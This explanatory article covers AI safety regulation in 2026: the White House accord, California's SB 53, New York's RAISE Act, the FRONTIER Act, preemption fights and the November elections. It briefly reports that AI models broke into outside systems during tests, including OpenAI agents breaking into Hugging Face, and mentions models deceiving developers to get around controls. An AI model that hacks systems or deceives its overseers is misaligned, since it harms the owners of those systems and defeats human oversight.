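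A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Preempting one normally requires an act of Congress or a federal rule that Congress has authorised. In a framework published in March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which existing federal law would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

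Political pressure may have achieved more than these legal theories. Colorado's 2024 act would have required companies to guard against discrimination by AI in decisions about things like jobs and loans. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to notify people. EPIC complains that the new law drops important safety and testing requirements. Polis had wanted to revise the act since he signed it, so the lawsuits may not have caused the change.

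The effect was clearer in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed a bill requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in June Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Voters had other reasons to choose between the two candidates, but supporting AI regulation evidently did not stop him from winning.

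### The White House accord

Federal officials began to take the dangers of AI more seriously during 2026. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. By September, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed that their models got into outside systems during tests.

On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.) As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company agreed to four layers of control:

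1. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

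The accord does not restrict deployment. A company whose auditor finds a serious fault should fix it, but no official can stop the company from releasing the model first. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The heads of Microsoft and the chip company AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

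Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). The text fits both views, because it leaves responsibility with the developers, as Sacks wants, but adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

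A signatory that breaks the accord faces no penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. If a company falsely told customers or investors that an auditor had approved its controls, they or a regulator might be able to sue it for deception under existing law. A company that quietly did less than it promised would be much safer from lawsuits. Trump could also retaliate informally, since his administration awards government contracts and decides which chips Nvidia may export, but that would be up to him because no rule requires it.

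On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on deadlines, according to CNA. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for setting up the controls. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then. An auditor hired on 31 December could have to wait a month for a minimum standard to check against. The auditor's reports go to the company's board, and the accord does not require them to be published, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether the companies have complied.

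### How companies have kept earlier promises

In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden White House that they would, among other things, test their models before release, protect the models' weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and publish what the models could and could not do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) broke the eight commitments into a detailed list of actions and scored all 16 companies on public evidence that they had taken them. Scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, each scored at least 60%. Scores were lowest for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

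These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. A company has good reasons not to publish how it guards its model weights, since thieves could use the details. Apple had also joined a year after the first group. The researchers found much of the wording too vague to show what a company had to do, so two reasonable people could score the same company differently.

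The more important finding is that the White House never set up a way to monitor the promises. More than two years later, the public still could not tell whether the companies had kept many of them. The 2026 accord improves on this by requiring an outside auditor, but the public still depends almost as much on what the companies choose to reveal.

Later promises have a mixed record too. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish safety policies and be open about how they applied them. In March 2025 Google let the public use Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before it published a report on the model's safety, and 60 British legislators later accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them, and it had described the first version as experimental. The commitments were too vague to settle whether making an experimental version public counts as a release.

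Companies can also rewrite their promises. In February 2026, Anthropic publicly announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause. Anyone who had relied on that pledge as a reason not to legislate then had to rely on something weaker. Still, company safety policies do have some effect. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development that August to meet its own policy.

### What the binding rules require

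California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, makes some of these promises enforceable. A large frontier developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a safety report with each new frontier model. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law also protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

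SB 53 does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model. A developer can weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore holds a developer to its current promises but does little to determine what those promises should be.

The Hugging Face break-in exposed a gap in the law. Under SB 53, a developer must report losing control of a model only if this causes death or injury, and the break-in injured nobody. But the law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had to report it. A disclosure law can easily miss the most informative events if legislators define "incident" before they have seen many incidents.

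In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own plan required. OpenAI replied that it had complied and that the plan's wording was ambiguous. No fine under SB 53 is publicly known. If companies can avoid penalties because their plans are ambiguous, they will have a reason to write vague plans, and a court or the attorney general will have to decide how much vagueness to allow.

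New York's RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's SB 53, although it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the June 2026 federal draft, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It requires outside audits in addition to the duties that California imposes.

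The EU gives officials more power. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test a model itself and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers do not, however, need approval before they release a model. As of early December, four months after the powers took effect, no fine under them was publicly known.

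| | What it mainly requires | Can officials stop a release? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December |
| California, SB 53 | Published safety plans and incident reports | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster incident reports | No | Applies from January 2027 |
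| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety plans and outside audits | No | Passed in 2026 |
| Colorado's replacement act | Notices to people affected by AI decisions | No | Signed in May 2026, replacing an act that never took effect |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Documentation, and risk reduction for the most capable models | Not in advance, but they can restrict or withdraw a model | Enforceable since August 2026 |

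Much of the argument about restricting deployment is therefore about laws that do not restrict it. None of the American laws in the table lets an official block a model's deployment, and New York legislators dropped the one provision that would have come close.

### The FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft of a federal AI law. In July they introduced its rules for frontier developers as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act.

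The bill would cover anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, and larger companies would have more duties. All of them would have to publish a report on each new model and disclose critical safety incidents. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million in revenue over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. Those with $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether their precautions were good enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

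The bill defines "good enough" in an unusual way. A developer would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe until the model's expected benefits outweighed it. An assessor would have to make the same uncertain comparison as in the six-month delay example.

The bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), goes further than any of the state laws by letting the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use. The secretary would first have to find that the model posed an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. A provisional order could last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

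Unlike an approval system, the bill would let developers release models without asking permission unless the secretary stepped in. It would also bar every other federal official, including the president, from blocking a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. Someone who fears improvised emergency bans might therefore prefer the bill to no law at all.

An emergency order would do little about an open-weight model that the public had already downloaded, because it would bind the developer, its affiliates and people acting with them, but not others who have a copy. The bill also protects the licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if they were careless. Few firms might take the job without that protection, but the protection removes a reason to be thorough, and the developer would still choose and pay its assessor.

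The definition of an incident is better than California's in that it would include losing control of a frontier model even if no one was hurt. Under it, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

### Should federal rules replace state ones?

The June draft would have imposed a three-year block on state laws governing how developers build AI models. On 16 June, 203 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to remove this provision. Bullock called the draft the best federal plan for frontier safety so far, but thought its block on state laws would make it do more harm than good.

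The July bill was narrower. It would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws such as those against fraud. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed much of the bill but objected that it still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

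The word "new" is misleading because the clause would also have affected existing laws. It would have stopped states from enforcing such obligations as well as adopting them, and Trahan's office named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. The section on state laws also had no expiry date, unlike the three-year freeze in the June draft.

Federal law can override state law completely or set a minimum that states may exceed. Since 1978 states have been barred from regulating airline fares, even to give passengers more protection. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state can require employers to pay more but not less. The July bill treated developers' duties like airline fares. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes that would treat them like the minimum wage, so state laws more protective than the federal one would survive and weaker ones would be overridden.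 She had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Suppose federal law gave a developer 15 days to report an incident. New York could not enforce its 72-hour limit under the July version, but it could under Trahan's new version. The comparison would be harder if a state required a brief report within 72 hours and federal law required a detailed one within 15 days, because each rule would be more protective in some way. Courts might have to settle many such comparisons.

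Matt Schruers, who heads the technology lobby CCIA, wants a single national standard. At a debate on 1 December, he said some state laws require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the information they could use to do it. He warned that inconsistent laws are hardest on small businesses and that some services might leave states where compliance is too difficult (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

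These are real problems, but the FRONTIER Act would not solve them. It leaves state laws on children's safety alone, and the frontier laws it overrides do not apply to small businesses that merely use AI. A better reason for a national standard is that the risks cross state lines, as Obernolte and Trahan argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Developers usually offer the same model everywhere, so California could in effect decide how cautious they must be in Texas. The federal government also has intelligence about foreign hackers and weapons that state regulators lack.

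Fiefia, who took part in the same debate, largely agreed that catastrophic risks are a federal matter. But he wants states to keep their power over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety, and he objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". States can try different rules, and Congress can copy the ones that work. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation similarly argues in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that states have acted for two decades while Congress stalled.

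Under a federal floor, developers' compliance costs would depend on how different the state laws become. California and New York now have fairly similar laws, so complying with both should not cost much more than complying with one. If 20 states each required a separate audit, companies could spend a lot of money proving much the same thing 20 times. A federal law could prevent this by making states accept one audit, while still letting them set higher standards.

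### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The poll doesn't show how many want limits on releasing models, because the question combined AI with data centres. Many people dislike data centres because of their electricity use, and voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them. In a survey earlier in the year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked about regulation directly and found that 65%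 of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, thought the government had done too little to regulate AI (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

The elections made a law that simply overrides the states much less likely. Saxena (2026) wrote in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped in September for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote in December. Instead, Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, since he has not agreed to her changes. Her version would also require developers to disclose more when AI helps build new AI. If Congress doesn't pass the bill by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

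A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. It would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists to protect the public. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, would instead let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the operators and developers. This is closer to what Sacks recommends, because it relies on courts.

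Trump can veto any of these. Overriding him takes two thirds of both houses, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. But he has said he does not mind guardrails, so he might sign a modest bill. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, expected a comprehensive law within a year. States may act sooner, because Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

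### Effects on safety and innovation

SB 53 was in force throughout 2026, and developers still released more capable models every few months, so the law has not stopped frontier development in California. It has not prevented every serious incident either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that year. We can't tell from this how much difference the law made, because we don't know how many models or incidents there would have been without it.

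Researchers will find the effects of these laws hard to measure even with more time. SB 53 covers nearly every leading American developer, so there is no similar group of companies outside the law to compare them with. Most start-ups are exempt from the heaviest duties, so the founding of many new AI companies would not prove that those duties are cheap. And since Colorado's 2024 act never took effect, nobody can check the Common Sense Institute's forecast of its cost.

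Incident reports may provide the first useful evidence. If outsiders keep discovering serious incidents that developers failed to report, disclosure laws are failing at their most basic task. If developers do report them, regulators could see whether the same fault turns up at several companies and whether it becomes rarer after a warning. Regulators could also compare the reports with the findings of the auditors hired under the accord, if the companies make those findings public.
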